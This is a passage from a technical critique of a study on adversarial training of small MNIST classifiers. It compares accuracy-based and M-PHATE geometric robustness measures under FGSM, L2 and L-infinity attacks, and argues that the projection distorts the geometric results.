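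| Budget | FGSM networks, accuracy lost | $L_2$ networks, accuracy lost | $L_\infty$ networks, accuracy lost | $L_\infty$ networks, displacement | $L_\infty$ networks, recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.105 | 0.112 | 0.044 | 0.095 | 0.77 |
| 16/255 | 0.186 | 0.220 | 0.089 | 0.153 | 0.55 |
| 32/255 | 0.326 | 0.398 | 0.173 | 0.233 | 0.30 |

The $L_\infty$ networks look the most robust by accuracy, since they lost the least at every budget. But they also had the largest displacement and the lowest recovery of the three adversarially trained types, so they look the least robust geometrically. The FGSM networks had the smallest displacement and the highest recovery.

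Ismalej and colleagues also used M-PHATE to follow clean images through all 50 epochs of training. At a budget of 16/255, the paths in the second hidden layer were harder to follow than those in the first, and of the three adversarially trained types, the FGSM networks looked most like the ordinary ones. These are impressions from the plots and were not measured.

### An easier test for one type of network

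The two rankings conflict mainly because they are based on different attacks. The accuracy figures come from each network's own attack, and the $L_\infty$ attack is by far the weakest of the three.

Suppose the gradient for four pixels is (4, 2, −1, 0.4) and $\epsilon = 0.1$. FGSM changes every pixel by 0.1. The $L_\infty$ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, which gives changes of 0.1, 0.05, −0.025 and 0.01. Both perturbations have the maximum allowed $L_\infty$ norm, 0.1, but the $L_\infty$ attack changes only one pixel by that much. On the MNIST images, with $\epsilon = 8/255$, the average $L_2$ length was 0.67 for FGSM and 0.16 for the $L_\infty$ attack. An ordinary network lost 0.232 of its accuracy to FGSM and 0.055 to the $L_\infty$ attack.

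The $L_\infty$ networks' loss of 0.044 at that budget is barely lower than the loss with no defence. The FGSM networks more than halved the loss caused by FGSM, a much harder attack, from 0.232 to 0.105.

The appendix includes the accuracy of every network under every attack. These are the losses at a budget of 16/255 (1.0 for the $L_2$ attack):

| Network trained on | Lost to FGSM | Lost to $L_2$ attack | Lost to $L_\infty$ attack |
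|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.597 | 0.464 | 0.127 |
| $L_\infty$ attack | 0.378 | 0.320 | 0.089 |
| $L_2$ attack | 0.231 | 0.220 | 0.050 |
| FGSM | 0.186 | 0.239 | 0.041 |

In every column, the $L_\infty$ networks did worst of the three adversarially trained types, even against the attack they had trained on. This also held at 8/255 and 32/255. $L_\infty$ training is therefore the weakest of the three defences both by accuracy under a common attack and by geometry.

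The conflict also disappears if displacement is measured under each network's own attack. At 32/255, the $L_\infty$ networks had a normalised displacement of 0.133 under the $L_\infty$ attack, and the FGSM networks had 0.206 under FGSM. By this comparison, the $L_\infty$ networks look more stable as well as more accurate.

Ismalej and colleagues also attribute the reversal to the choice of attack, and they recommend geometric measures partly because these can compare all networks on all attacks. But their appendix shows that accuracy can do this equally well. Their experiment most clearly supports comparing networks under the same attack at the same strength, whether or not the measure is geometric.

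Some difference remains when both models are tested with the same attack. With FGSM at 32/255, training on the $L_\infty$ attack cut the displacement by 28%, from 0.414 to 0.300, but cut the loss of accuracy by only 16%, from 0.856 to 0.721. Training on FGSM cut the displacement by 50% and the loss of accuracy by 62%. This is to be expected, because shortening an embedding's movement improves accuracy only if it keeps the embedding from crossing the decision boundary.

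### The same networks before projection

Because Ismalej and colleagues measured geometry after projection, M-PHATE itself may have shaped the results. It links a clean image to its perturbed version with the weight

$$w_i = e^{-(d_i/\sigma)^2}$$

where $d_i$ is the distance between their embeddings and $\sigma$ is the average of these distances. Suppose an attack moves every embedding by the same vector. Each $d_i$ then equals $\sigma$, so every link has a weight of $e^{-1}$, or 0.37, whether the vector has length 0.1 or 100. Distances within each slice do not change either. M-PHATE would therefore receive the same graph in both cases and could not tell a tiny shift from an enormous one. Real attacks do not move all embeddings alike, but the example shows that displacement in M-PHATE coordinates is not simply a scaled-down version of displacement among embeddings.

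The appendix repeats the measurements on the original 64-number embeddings. For ordinary networks under FGSM, neighbour recovery changes dramatically:

| Budget | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Recovery among embeddings | Recovery after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.893 | 0.806 | 1.000 | 0.783 |
| 16/255 | 0.893 | 0.296 | 0.874 | 0.247 |

In the original embedding space, 87% of the images perturbed with a budget of 16/255 still had their original among their ten nearest clean neighbours. After projection, most of the perturbed points appeared far from their originals, so the projection caused most of the apparent disruption.

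The same row is also direct evidence against treating closeness between clean and perturbed embeddings as robustness. The attack changed the network's prediction from right to wrong on at least 59.7% of the images, while 87.4% of the perturbed embeddings stayed near their originals. Both must therefore have happened for at least 47% of all images. A faithful plot of these embeddings would show clean and perturbed points together, even though the network has no defence.

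Distribution distance can miss errors for a different reason, since it ignores which clean point belongs to which perturbed one. If an attack swapped the positions of the 3s and the 5s, the clean and perturbed sets would occupy the same positions, and the distance would be zero even though every 3 and 5 was mislabeled. In the 4/255 row, a statistical test on the original embeddings found no sign of a difference between the clean and perturbed sets ($p = 0.92$), but the attack had already lowered the network's accuracy by 8.7 points.

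The original embeddings do support the ranking under a common FGSM attack. At 32/255, the squared distribution distance was 0.034 for ordinary networks, 0.017 for those trained on the $L_\infty$ attack, 0.015 for $L_2$ and 0.009 for FGSM, which is the same order as the loss of accuracy. Under the $L_2$ attack, they do not:

| Network trained on | Accuracy under $L_2$ attack | Squared MMD among embeddings | Squared MMD after projection |
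|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0.092 | 0.0152 | 0.0206 |
| $L_\infty$ attack | 0.248 | 0.0065 | 0.0140 |
| $L_2$ attack | 0.499 | 0.0072 | 0.0076 |
| FGSM | 0.389 | 0.0089 | 0.0076 |

Before projection, the $L_\infty$ networks had the smallest distribution distance between embeddings, though the difference from the $L_2$ networks is within the variation between seeds. The $L_\infty$ networks were also the least accurate of the three adversarially trained types. After projection, their distance was the largest of the three, so the projected measure happens to match accuracy better than the original one. This comparison is better evidence that geometry and accuracy measure different things than the headline comparison is, because all the networks face the same attack.

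None of these measurements tests robustness by current standards. Ismalej and colleagues used single-step attacks for both training and evaluation, and they acknowledge that small networks on MNIST may not represent larger ones. Networks trained on single-step attacks are known to sometimes learn to resist one large step while several smaller steps still fool them. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that CIFAR-10 networks trained with a randomised form of FGSM kept 43% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8/255 but 0% at 12/255. If any of the 45 adversarially trained networks failed in this way, their accuracy and geometry under a single-step attack would still look reassuring. Running AutoAttack on them would show whether this happened, and plotting the perturbed images it finds would show whether they still stay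 with their class.
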